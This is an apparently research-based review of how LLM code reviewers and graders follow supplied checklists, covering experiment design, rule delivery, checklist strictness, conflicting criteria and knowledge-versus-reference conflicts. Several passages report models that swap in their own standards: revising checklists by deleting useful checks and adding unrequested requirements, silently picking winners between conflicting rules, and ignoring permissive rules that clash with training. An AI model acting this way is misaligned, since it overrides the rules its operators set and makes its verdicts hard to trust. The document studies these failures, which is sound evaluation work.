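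The probability of at least 27 heads in 28 tosses is (28 + 1) ÷ 2²⁸, or about 0.00000011. Doubling it, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.00000022, or one in 4.6 million. Asgari and colleagues used the same test on reports whose verdict changed between two versions of a checklist.

To judge how large the effect is, the team needs the 65-point estimate and its precision, not the p-value. A common approximation for paired data gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 81 points.

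For C1, the test can't produce a significant result in the expected direction. The reviewer flagged 36 changes without the item, so the item could add at most four. Even if it added all four and lost none, the p-value would be 2 ÷ 2⁴ = 0.125. The usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six changed verdicts, all in the same direction. A team that tests all six items should set a stricter threshold, because six tests at 0.05 have about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if they are independent and no item has any effect. Dividing the threshold by six is a simple correction, and the C4 result is well below the corrected threshold.

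The results on the twins determine how to interpret the 65 points. If the reviewer flags three of the 40 C4 twins with the item and two without it, the reviewer can tell a direct call from one made through the wrapper. If it flags 28 twins with the item, C4 has only made it more likely to flag network code. The effect on violations would be the same in both cases.

### Non-delivery and non-use

The file-reference arm shows how the reviewer performs when it has to fetch the checklist. A low flag rate in this arm could mean that the reviewer never received the rule (non-delivery) or that it received the rule but did not apply it (non-use). Non-delivery calls for a change to the software, while non-use may call for a clearer rule, a different model or a separate check.

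To continue the invented example, suppose the logs show that the agent opens the checklist file in 40% of its runs. When it has C4 it should flag 70% of violations, as in the inlined arm, and otherwise 5%. The 5% comes from the item-removed arm. An agent that never opens the file has no checklist at all, so the team should confirm that the no-checklist arm gives a similar figure. The expected rate is:

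0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 28% + 3% = 31%

Inlining the checklist would therefore raise the C4 rate from 31% to 70%, so failure to deliver the checklist accounts for 39 points of the shortfall. The reviewer misses the remaining 30% of violations even with the rule in its prompt, so better delivery won't help with those.

This calculation assumes that whether the agent opens the file is unrelated to how difficult the case is. That may be wrong, since Opus 4.7 mostly skipped opening files in the Airbnb study when the change was small. Suppose half the C4 violations are easy and are flagged 90% of the time when C4 is inlined, half are hard and are flagged 50% of the time, and both kinds are flagged 5% of the time without C4. The average with C4 inlined is still 70%. If the agent opens the file for 80% of the easy changes and none of the hard ones, it still opens it in 40% of runs, but the expected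 flag rate is 39%. If it opens the file for 80% of the hard changes and none of the easy ones, the expected rate is 23%.

The calculation also assumes that a rule works as well in a tool result as in the prompt. The team should compare the estimate with the rate it measures in the file-reference arm. A rate close to 31% fits the simple explanation. If the rate is much lower, the agent may be opening the file mainly for hard cases, receiving only part of it, or giving less weight to text that arrives through a tool.

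The inlined arm is needed because logs alone can be misleading about the cause, as *A First Look* shows. In 242 of the 248 runs where an unaided coding agent broke a project's rule, it had never opened the file containing the rule, which strongly suggests that non-delivery was the cause. The researchers then quoted the rule in a file that loads automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 77% of runs instead of 37%, but it ran required checks in 42% of runs, as before, and it still never refused to work on projects that ban AI contributions. Better delivery improved disclosure, but the other two rules had a problem that the logs alone could not have revealed. These agents were writing code, so the percentages don't carry over to reviewers.

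Measuring how often an agent opens its instructions also takes repeated runs. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to measure how often coding agents load a relevant skill by repeating identical tasks and reading the traces. Before their main experiment, each skill must load in 60 out of 60 runs in one reference setup. That result would put the lower 95% confidence bound on the true rate just above 95%, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Few security teams would want a weaker result if they plan to rely on the reviewer to fetch its own rules. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a tool that avoids the problem by matching rules to files with fixed path patterns and inserting the text of those rules into the prompt.

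### What can distort the result

A checklist item may hint at the planted flaw. Suppose the test version of C4 adds "for example, don't use `requests.post` in the refund service", and most of the violations do that. The reviewer then only has to match a string, and its score is weak evidence that it would catch a direct call through another library. The team should test the production wording and write violations that take several forms, including some that share no words with the rule. Ideally, whoever writes the changes works from a description of the company's practice, without access to the checklist text.

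Changes that violate two items hide the effect of both. Asgari and colleagues call a catch unique when the output fails only one checklist item, and removing an item changes the verdict only when the catch is unique. If a C4 change also contains an access key, the reviewer can fail it under C2 with or without C4. If ten of the 40 C4 changes contained a key and the reviewer always caught it, those ten would contribute nothing to the difference. The measured effect would fall from 65 points to about 49, even though the reviewer applied C4 in the same way.

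The reviewer may also flag a change for an unrelated reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a pull request that let users of one project reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked it because of a separate problem in how the browser displayed secrets, so fixing what it reported would have left the access flaw in place. For their own benchmark, they wrote down the target flaw and acceptable descriptions of it before grading any review, and scored the verdict separately from whether the reviewer had identified the flaw.

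A security team can record the file, lines and violated rule for each planted flaw, and count a flag only if a finding matches all three. Matching the location alone isn't enough, because on a C5 change the reviewer may point to the right line but make a general objection, such as that the hash has no secret key. If it does so equally often with and without C5, those flags cancel out in the checklist effect, but they would inflate a catch rate measured only in the inlined arm.

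Some unrelated flags don't cancel out, because the tested item prompts them. C4 may lead the reviewer to examine network code more closely, notice a missing timeout, and fail the change without objecting to the direct call. It therefore helps to calculate the effect twice, once for all flags and once for findings that match the planted flaw. If the first figure is much larger, the item is changing verdicts without the reviewer applying the rule.

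## Evidence that the checklist sets the verdict

The best evidence that a checklist can set a verdict comes from models that grade written reports rather than review code. Asgari and colleagues had models judge the same security reports with different checklists and with no checklist.

### Same reports, different checks

The reports describe 12 invented cloud environments. Each has an inventory, a short list of facts about its configuration, in which the researchers planted two security problems. In one, anyone on the internet can read a storage container full of payroll files, and the account that holds the container has logging switched off. Each environment has two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem attributed to the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. There are 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones in total.

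The judge read the inventory, the report and one of two sets of yes/no checks, and passed the report only if every answer was yes. One set had six hand-written checks per environment, such as whether the report mentions that logging is off for the payroll account. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other set from the inventory alone, with twelve checks per environment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the default judge, and Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also served as judges in repeats of the main comparisons.

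| Correct reports that passed | Six hand-written checks | Twelve model-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Sonnet, same checks as one paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Sonnet, each check scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Range over the three judges, yes/no checklist | 95.8–100% | 0–4.2% |

With Sonnet, both sets of checks caught every flawed report in all three layouts, so the strictness of the model-written checks didn't improve detection. The model-written checks failed correct reports for lacking things the task never required, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

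When the researchers removed the checks and asked only whether each report was correct, all three judges passed every correct report. They also passed most of the reports that had missed a planted problem (100% for Sonnet, 83% for Haiku and 75% for Opus).

The checks had a large effect on Sonnet's verdicts. Without them, it failed none of the reports. With the model-written set it failed about 96% of correct reports, and with the hand-written set it failed 100% of reports with a missed problem. The model-written set led Sonnet to enforce requirements that it had not applied on its own, which is the behaviour an organisation needs for a house rule like C4.

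These comparisons replace a whole checklist, so they don't isolate the effect of one item. A test with shorter lists comes closer to isolating it. Sonnet caught 52% of the flawed reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74% with four, and 100% with six, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. The other items on the list had little influence on how Sonnet answered a given check. Moving a check to a longer or shorter list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers, about as many as running the same list twice did.

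A judge that follows its checks this closely may miss problems they don't cover. In a larger set of reports, Asgari and colleagues added a real exposure to each inventory after the checks were written. Using the hand-written checks, the judge caught none of the 12 reports that failed to mention the exposure, but it caught all 12 using a version with an open question about any other weakness. The payment service should likewise tell its reviewer to report serious problems that C1 to C6 don't cover.

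The choice of judge mattered much more when the instructions were vague. Asgari and colleagues also had the judges rate reports from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and usefulness, and passed only those with top marks. Haiku then passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A prompt that asks a reviewer to score the security of a change out of five would probably have the same problem, because each model applies a different standard for a five.

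### Requiring every check to pass

Even good checks can produce a strict verdict when a single failure is enough to fail the whole report. If a correct report passes check *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the checks make their mistakes independently, then:

P(correct report passes) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a report must pass ten independent checks, and each check wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct reports will pass all ten. Someone who inspected any one of these checks would find it right on 95% of correct reports and see little reason to change it.

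If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, the share of correct reports that pass all ten ranges from 95%, when the checks all fail the same reports, down to 50%, when no two fail the same one. In the cloud experiment, multiplying the individual pass rates predicted the actual overall pass rate to within two percentage points for 12 versions of the checklist.

Most items on a code review checklist don't apply to a given change and should rarely cause a false alarm, but a long checklist has many chances to produce one. If each of the 273 rows in *Code Review That Scales* wrongly failed 0.5% of acceptable changes, independently of the others, about a quarter of those changes would pass all 273.

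One remedy is to pass reports that fail one check. Asgari and colleagues tried this with another model-written checklist, under which 5.6% of correct reports had passed. Allowing one "no" raised that pass rate to 69.4% with the judge's answers unchanged. A model had already reworded the checks over three rounds, but the rate had stayed at 5.6%.

Tolerating one failed item would be dangerous in a security review. The published answers for the payroll environment show that the hand-written checks caught five of its six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one check and would have passed if one failure were allowed. An otherwise faultless change that logs a hashed customer number breaks only C5, so a merge gate that allowed one failed item would never stop it. The payment service would do better to find the items that cause most of its false alarms, and either reword them or let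 them produce a warning without blocking the merge.

### Borderline cases and layout

The cloud reports were synthetic, and their author decided which were correct. To test the effect against human judgments, Asgari and colleagues used RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked the claims that the source text doesn't support. They took 160 responses, half of them faithful to their sources, and had Sonnet judge them using generic checks that Opus wrote.

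| Instructions to the judge | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful responses that passed by 36 percentage points and raised the share of unfaithful ones caught by only 2.5 points. Among answers to questions, a few checks caused most of the wrong rejections. One check rejected any conclusion or inference the source didn't directly support, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers, depending on the run. But answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference, and the human annotators had accepted it.

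Multiplying the checks' pass rates predicts the overall pass rate less well here. One other check failed 15 to 17 of the same 40 answers, and another failed 11 to 14. If the three checks had made their mistakes independently, about 19% of the faithful answers would have passed all three. But 34% passed all ten checks, so the checks must often have failed the same answers.

When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to how the judge combined the checks, since a judge reading them together can pass a response despite one borderline inference. The layout of the checks had made almost no difference to the cloud reports, where a recommendation was either present or absent.

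Under the house rules, it is usually clear whether a call goes through the wrapper, but it may be unclear whether a device number counts as a "customer identifier" under C5. If the payment service's team writes its rules as a paragraph and asks for an overall verdict, the reviewer may excuse a doubtful violation of C5 because the rest of the change is good. Asking for a separate answer on each item avoids this, but the rules then need to state their exceptions. With RAGTruth, a revised checklist that exempted paraphrase and light inference raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 43% to 71% on a held-out set, while the catch rate fell only from 91% to 89%.

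### Criteria and answer keys

Judges can also agree strongly for reasons other than the criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. More expensive models gave nearly the same grades as cheaper ones.

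Lin then removed parts of the marking guide for 12 of the questions. With the full guide, agreement was 0.880, measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. Without the criteria, but with the official answer, it was 0.888, so the criteria added no measurable agreement. Without the official answer as well, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves. On the questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between scores fell to about a third.

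A code reviewer never has an official answer. C5 describes what to look for, but the prompt doesn't state that line 42 logs a hashed customer number. The judges of the cloud reports had much more help, because they had the full inventory and some of the hand-written checks named the exposed container and its storage account. This help may explain much of their close agreement, so reviewers with the same checklist may not agree as closely about code.

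### Security checklists in review prompts

A few studies have put security criteria into prompts for reviewing real code. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used 534 files from four open-source projects. Human reviewers had found a security defect in every file. One prompt only asked for security defects, another told the model to use CWE as a reference, and a third listed ten broad CWE categories. The researchers read each response to see whether it identified the defect, at least in part. The original models are now old, and DeepSeek-R1 is a later addition from 2025.

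| Prompt | GPT-4: found the defect | GPT-4: nothing useful | DeepSeek-R1: found the defect | DeepSeek-R1: nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 8.5% | 57.9% | 11.9% | 32.8% |
| "Use CWE as a reference" | 8.9% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 25.4% |
| Ten CWE categories listed | 12.9% | 41.1% | 10.9% | 26.6% |

The remaining responses reported some other defect, which the researchers could not confirm. With either CWE prompt, the share of these responses rose from 34% to 46% for GPT-4 and from 55% to at least 62% for DeepSeek-R1. Mentioning CWE made both models report more problems, but only GPT-4 with the full list found noticeably more of the known ones. Since every file had a defect, the study couldn't measure false alarms. It also had no placebo list, so some of GPT-4's gain may have come from having any list at all.

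Listing CWE's categories instead of just naming CWE is similar to inlining a checklist instead of just naming it. But GPT-4 had learned about CWE in training and could use that knowledge without looking anything up, which a reviewer given only the name of a private checklist can't do.

A later study, *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found that adding a list of relevant CWE types to the prompt could make a model's reviews less accurate. It tested two open models on 345 programs with security problems and 337 without, all from code reviews at Huawei. The list lowered Qwen 2.5's precision (the share of reported problems that were real) from 74% to 62% and its recall (the share of real problems that it reported) from 41% to 31%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 also did worse on both measures.

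One example shows how a list can create false findings. With the list, Qwen identified two of the three real problems in a C function, though it gave the wrong line for one. It also reported two problems that weren't there, including command injection in code that never runs a system command. Command injection was on the list, and Qwen seems to have taken the list as suggestions for what to report. Even so, the engineers who rated the review comments preferred those written with the list. They judged 33% of Qwen's comments accurate and specific with the list, compared with 22% without it.

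Peng and colleagues got better results from 38 narrow procedures, each with its own prompts for one type of problem. Their software runs only the procedures that could apply to the code, so it skips the memory-leak procedure when the code allocates no memory. Precision rose to 75% and recall to 63%. The filtering explains only part of the improvement, because recall fell to 43% when the researchers kept it but removed the detailed prompts. Those prompts also tell the model to trace variables and data flows, so the gain doesn't come from clearer criteria alone.

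Yarotskyi, Pereira and Campos (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, came closer to testing how a rule's wording affects verdicts on code. They gave five models 42 Java functions and 16 OWASP practices for checking user input. The models had to decide whether each practice applied to a function and whether the function followed it. Experts had already made the same judgments by hand. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

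| Model | Practice description | Plus CWE types and bad examples | Plus explicit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The explicit conditions stated what counted as following a practice and what counted as breaking it. On average, they helped GPT-4o mini considerably and the other models little or not at all, but they had large effects on some single practices. For example, checking input after decoding it often depends on settings outside the function. The explicit conditions told the models to look only at the function's own parameters, and GPT-4.1 mini's score on this practice rose from about 0.46 to 1.00. In other cases, strict conditions made the models reject valid checks that didn't match the description.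 A company that wants C4 to cover every outbound call should therefore avoid wording that describes only the usual kind of call.

All the prompts in this study included the practice, so the results can't show what the models would have decided without it. But models can differ widely when they apply the same text to code. With only the practice description, F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.89, partly because the study included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The choice of model may therefore matter far more for code review than it did for the cloud reports.

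Models can also apply narrow, project-specific rules. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, built a system that turns a single bug fix into a rule and looks for other code that breaks it. One fix in the Linux kernel produced the rule that a certain function can return a null pointer, so the caller must check the result before using it. Ordinary program analysis found 197 places that used the function. A model checked each one against the rule and flagged ten, of which four were real violations.

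The system checked the kernel against 135 such rules and reported more than 22,000 possible violations. In a sample of 400 of these, 246 were real. Wu and colleagues gave the model some advantages that a reviewer wouldn't have, since each prompt contained one rule and a piece of code that the rule was known to concern. Many of the rules also apply familiar principles, such as checking for null pointers, to particular functions, so a capable model might have found some of the same bugs without being given the rules.

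### From grading reports to reviewing code

For a reviewer to catch a direct call under C4, it has to notice the call and then apply the rule to it:

P(flag) = P(notices the call) × P(applies C4, given that it noticed)

Grading experiments mostly measure how often a judge applies a check to what it has noticed, because the judge is given a short report and a list of facts. Suppose a reviewer notices only 74% of the direct calls that violate C4, and applies the rule to 95% of those it notices. Ignoring flags raised for unrelated reasons, it will flag about 70% of violations, the rate in the invented example for C4, even though it follows the rule almost as consistently as Sonnet followed its checks.

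A security team can test whether the reviewer fails to notice the call or fails to apply C4 by adding a run in which the prompt points to the relevant line and asks whether it complies with the checklist. If the flag rate rises from 70% to 95%, most of the misses came from failing to notice the call. If it stays at 70%, the reviewer is failing to apply C4 even when shown the call. The team should also run this prompt on the compliant twins, because pointing to a line may make the reviewer more likely to flag it.

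Another difficulty with the CWE and OWASP studies is that their criteria were already public. A model that reports more access-control flaws after reading "Improper Access Control" probably knew the rule already, and the list may only have reminded it to look. *SecureReviewer* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why retrieved review templates helped less when a model had already been fine-tuned on security reviews. A reminder works only for rules the model already knows, such as C1 to C3.

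The cloud experiment is better evidence on this point, because Sonnet passed every correct report when it had no checks and failed nearly all of them when the checks required extra content. The checks seem unlikely to have caused so large a change merely by reminding Sonnet to be thorough. But a model from the same family had written those requirements, and many models would treat advice on fixing a problem as good practice. Sonnet may have readily enforced the requirements once a check mentioned them.

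C6 would be a harder test because it requires the reviewer to accept a use of MD5 that it may otherwise reject. The exemptions in the RAGTruth checklist made Sonnet more lenient than it was under the strict checks they replaced, but it passed more of the faithful responses with no checklist than with the exemptions. None of these experiments shows a checklist causing a model to pass something it would otherwise have failed.

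## Evidence that reviewers supply standards of their own

Even a reviewer that follows its checklist may need some other standard when no item clearly covers the code, when two items conflict, or when an item contradicts what the model learned in training. A company can fill a gap with a clearer rule and settle a conflict by deciding which rule has priority, but a reviewer may keep overriding a rule that contradicts its training, however clear the wording.

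The main risk with C4 is that it may leave unclear what counts as an outbound call, though a model has probably learned nothing that contradicts the rule. C5 and C6 may both contradict what a model learned, C5 by being stricter and C6 by being more lenient. C4 and C5 can also conflict with each other.

The evidence on all three cases comes from safety classifiers, graded reports and question answering, so applying it to security reviewers is an inference.

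### Where the checklist is silent

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, deliberately created gaps in the policies given to guardrail models, which are safety classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Some guardrails accept a written policy with each request, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. The researchers took conversations that violated such a policy and removed only the rules each one violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. This is the same comparison as the item-removed arm of a reviewer test.

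When the researchers removed only the rule that a conversation violated, Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for applying custom policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three setups mostly answered "safe", so the models weren't enforcing one fixed idea of unsafe content regardless of the prompt. But when other rules remained in the prompt, the models often flagged conversations that violated none of them.

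A model may have stretched a neighbouring rule to cover the conversation, or having a list may have made it more likely to find a violation. The published rates can't separate these explanations. A security reviewer that behaved this way would flag few C4 violations with no checklist, but many when given only the other five rules. The measured effect of adding C4 would then be small, even though the reviewer had learned nothing about the wrapper in training.

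Li and colleagues also found that DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when they reordered the policy's rules, even though the order doesn't affect the correct verdict on any conversation. All these models are small, and the researchers ran the tests to motivate their own guardrail, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a large current model would perform.

A rule can also leave some cases undecided. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even with a fairly detailed rubric, a model has to decide whether a borderline case fits the criterion. At the payment service, a new analytics library might send usage data to its vendor without any call in the company's own code. If the reviewer passes the change, it has decided that C4 doesn't cover calls made by libraries. Another reviewer could reasonably decide the opposite, and neither would have broken the rule as written.

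Vague wording makes such gaps larger. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. It may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. A rule such as "handle customer data responsibly" would leave a security reviewer just as free to apply its own standard.

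### What models add when they revise a checklist

Asking a model to fill the gaps in a checklist can reveal the standards it would prefer. Asgari and colleagues asked three Claude models to find ambiguities in the checks for their cloud security reports, identify flaws that no check would catch, and revise the checks. Each model did this for four rounds. Sonnet then used the revised checks to grade 108 reports, of which 36 were correct.

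The researchers started from two checklists. One was the hand-written set, and Opus had produced the other by revising its own checks after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. Opus's set included the open question about any other weakness, which had caught all 12 reports that omitted an unforeseen exposure. The revising models never saw those exposures.

| Who revised the checks | Correct reports passed, starting from the hand-written checks | Unforeseen omissions caught, starting from the label-taught checks |
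|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting point) | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two separate runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, with the number of checks fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |

The hand-written checks became stricter mainly because the models added requirements for advice on fixing the problems. The original set had one such requirement across the 12 environments, and Opus's final set had 13. For the payroll environment, three of Opus's nine final checks each failed every correct report. They required things the task had not asked for: a recommendation to close the public container, a mention of missing logs on a second storage account, and a mention of minor gaps such as missing resource locks.

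The models moved in the other direction when they started from the label-taught checks, and they lost coverage. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every environment and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". For the payroll environment, it objected that the question's example hinted at access-key weaknesses that didn't exist. It hadn't seen the exposure, an account whose keys nobody had changed for 400 days. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a closed list of expected items, while Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question.

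The models moved both checklists towards their own standard for a good report, rather than simply making them stricter or looser, and deleted useful checks in the process. Across 12 series of revisions, they deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch a particular flawed report, and two had contributed to failing a correct one.

Tests that a model writes for itself may not reveal this problem. In an earlier attempt to repair a model-written checklist, a model wrote 72 test reports and the verdict it expected for each. The judge agreed with 71 or 72 of those verdicts in every round, but the checklist passed only 5.6% of the researchers' correct reports. The model had written its "good" reports to the same standard as its checks. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

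The result was similar in the RAGTruth test, which used human labels. One round of self-review lowered the share of faithful responses that passed, from 71.4% to 46.4%. The model had removed an exemption for minor errors that it had learned from the labels.

In all these experiments, the models wrote checks, and they may apply a different standard when they judge reports. The same three models had passed every correct cloud report when given no checks, so none of them required advice about fixes in that setting. The results therefore don't mean that a reviewer using C1 to C6 will add such a requirement. They are more worrying for a company that asks a model to tidy up its checklist. The reviewer could then base its verdicts faithfully on every item, but the checklist would no longer contain the company's standard.

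All the revising models came from one vendor, and most of the reports were synthetic. Models from another vendor might add something other than advice on fixes.

Running separate reviews with and without the supplied rules can help show whose standard led to a finding. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system at the company GA technologies. One of its agents works from the source code alone. Another receives a short trigger for every rule in the repository, selects the rules that seem relevant, and opens only those. The first agent's findings can't come from the rule files, but the second agent's findings might still reflect general standards it learned in training.

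### Where items conflict

Suppose a partner's refund service puts the customer number in its web addresses, such as `/refunds/48210733`, and the payment service's wrapper logs the full address of every call. The change violates C5 if the developer uses the wrapper, because the customer number is logged, and C4 if the developer calls the partner directly.

Both versions fail the checklist if it is read literally, so the refund page has to wait until someone changes the wrapper, the partner's interface or the rules. A reviewer that passes either version has given one rule priority over the other without any instruction in the checklist to do so.

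Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this "silent value completion": a judge gives a definite verdict that requires an extra premise and doesn't state the premise. They study judges that choose the better of two responses. For each criterion *k*, let *x*ₖ be +1 if the first response is better, −1 if the second is better, and 0 if they are equal. If the criteria have weights *w*ₖ, the first response wins when:

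*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > 0

When the instructions don't fix the weights, they support one response over another only if it wins under every permitted set of weights. The version that uses the wrapper scores +1 against the direct call on C4 and −1 on C5, so its total is *w*₄ − *w*₅. Which version is better therefore depends on whether C4 or C5 matters more, and the checklist doesn't specify that.

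To test whether judges respect this limit, Pan and colleagues built 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic. Five yes/no criteria covered correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the prompt listed which answer was better on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. They could name a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The prompt also banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

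Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, correctly judged all 2,855 pairs that had a clear winner or were equal. On the 1,345 conflicts, where the correct answer was "underdetermined", they picked a winner in between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the answers, GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times on 766 of the conflicts, and so picked opposite answers. Across all the models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap. All 577 favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, which was the majority rule the prompt had banned.

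The refund example has one rule on each side, so siding with the majority gives no answer. In the 518 conflicts with an equal split, no model chose the same answer before and after the swap. Four models sometimes picked a winner, always the answer in position A. A reviewer without reasoning might therefore decide between C4 and C5 just as arbitrarily, and decide differently the next time.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the judge had exact scores and an explicit rule, but performance was less consistent when the judge had to read the answers.

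| What the judge had to work with | Judge | Unsupported winners |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores and an explicit rule | Three open models with reasoning | 2 of 9,720 |
| Text of the answers and an explicit rule | Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 84 of 400 |
| Text of the answers and an explicit rule | Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 31 of 400 |
| Text of the answers and an explicit rule | GPT-6.1-sol | 0 of 400 |
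| Text of the answers, with no rule for trade-offs | GPT-6.1-sol | 176 of 400 |

In 119 of the 176 cases in the last row, or 29.8% of all 400 conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol didn't state the premise behind its choice. Misreading explains few of the 176, because the model scored every criterion correctly in 153. The comparison with the row above is imperfect because the two prompts also asked for different output formats. Even so, the result suggests that a strong model can withhold a verdict when it has a rule for doing so, but often doesn't without one.

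An explicit rule for conflicting criteria doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognise the conflict. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of chatbot responses for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. With the explicit rule in its prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16, its own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from the raters'. A code reviewer could similarly decide that a web address isn't a "customer identifier" and pass the wrapper version without noticing that C4 and C5 conflict.

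The payment service could add a line telling the reviewer to fail any change that can't satisfy both C4 and C5, and refer it to the security team. It could also give C5 priority, but then it should check that engineers agree with the resulting verdicts. Pan and colleagues used a declared range of weights to decide an extra 2.5% of comparisons in a large set of human ratings. These decisions disagreed with the raters' overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons where one response was clearly better.

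### Where an item contradicts what the model learned

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model judges grade answers when their instructions contradict their knowledge. Thirteen models were told to grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer, which the researchers then replaced with a wrong one. For a question whose correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the wrong reference might be another goalkeeper or somebody with no connection to football. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the answer that matched the wrong reference and reject Buffon.

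The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the judges lost on science questions.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The judges could do the task itself, since a judge's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers chose a wrong reference that matched the judge's own answer. Accuracy also fell less on facts that change quickly, which a model has probably learned less about.

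The type of error matters for C5 and C6. For each wrong reference, the judge graded one answer that matched it and one that was true. A judge that used only its own knowledge would get both wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8% on the science questions with random references. Across the judges, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference. This pattern fits a judge that accepts an answer only if it matches the reference and is true.

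This type of code reviewer would add the checklist to its general standards but would not let the checklist override them. It would enforce C4 and C5, which add prohibitions, but ignore C6, which removes one. A company that tested only prohibitions would conclude that the reviewer followed the checklist.

Some judges also made the opposite error. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2% on the same questions, which it could do only by accepting more than a quarter of the true answers that contradicted the reference. The equivalent mistake at the payment service would be to pass a hashed customer number because hashing is normally good practice. C5 is therefore also at some risk, though a reviewer can object to hashed identifiers without accepting anything it learned to reject. C4 should be the safest of the three, since the model has not previously learned anything about the wrapper.

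Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction to GPT-4o reduced its loss on science questions with random references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, though this helped when the wrong reference was plausible. Models with built-in reasoning did much better, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. A current reasoning model may therefore follow C6 most of the time.

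A language-model reviewer may not always apply the checklist it is given. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when it graded answers, and warns that stronger models may not remove the problem. Its evidence about newer models is less direct. GPT-5.2 showed the steepest performance loss when the information supplied conflicted with its knowledge, but this was on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, not on grading against a reference. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that oppose common training conventions, was motivated by the concern that models become strongly biased towards those conventions. A checklist rule that permits MD5 is a mild example of such an instruction.

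### Reversing the criterion

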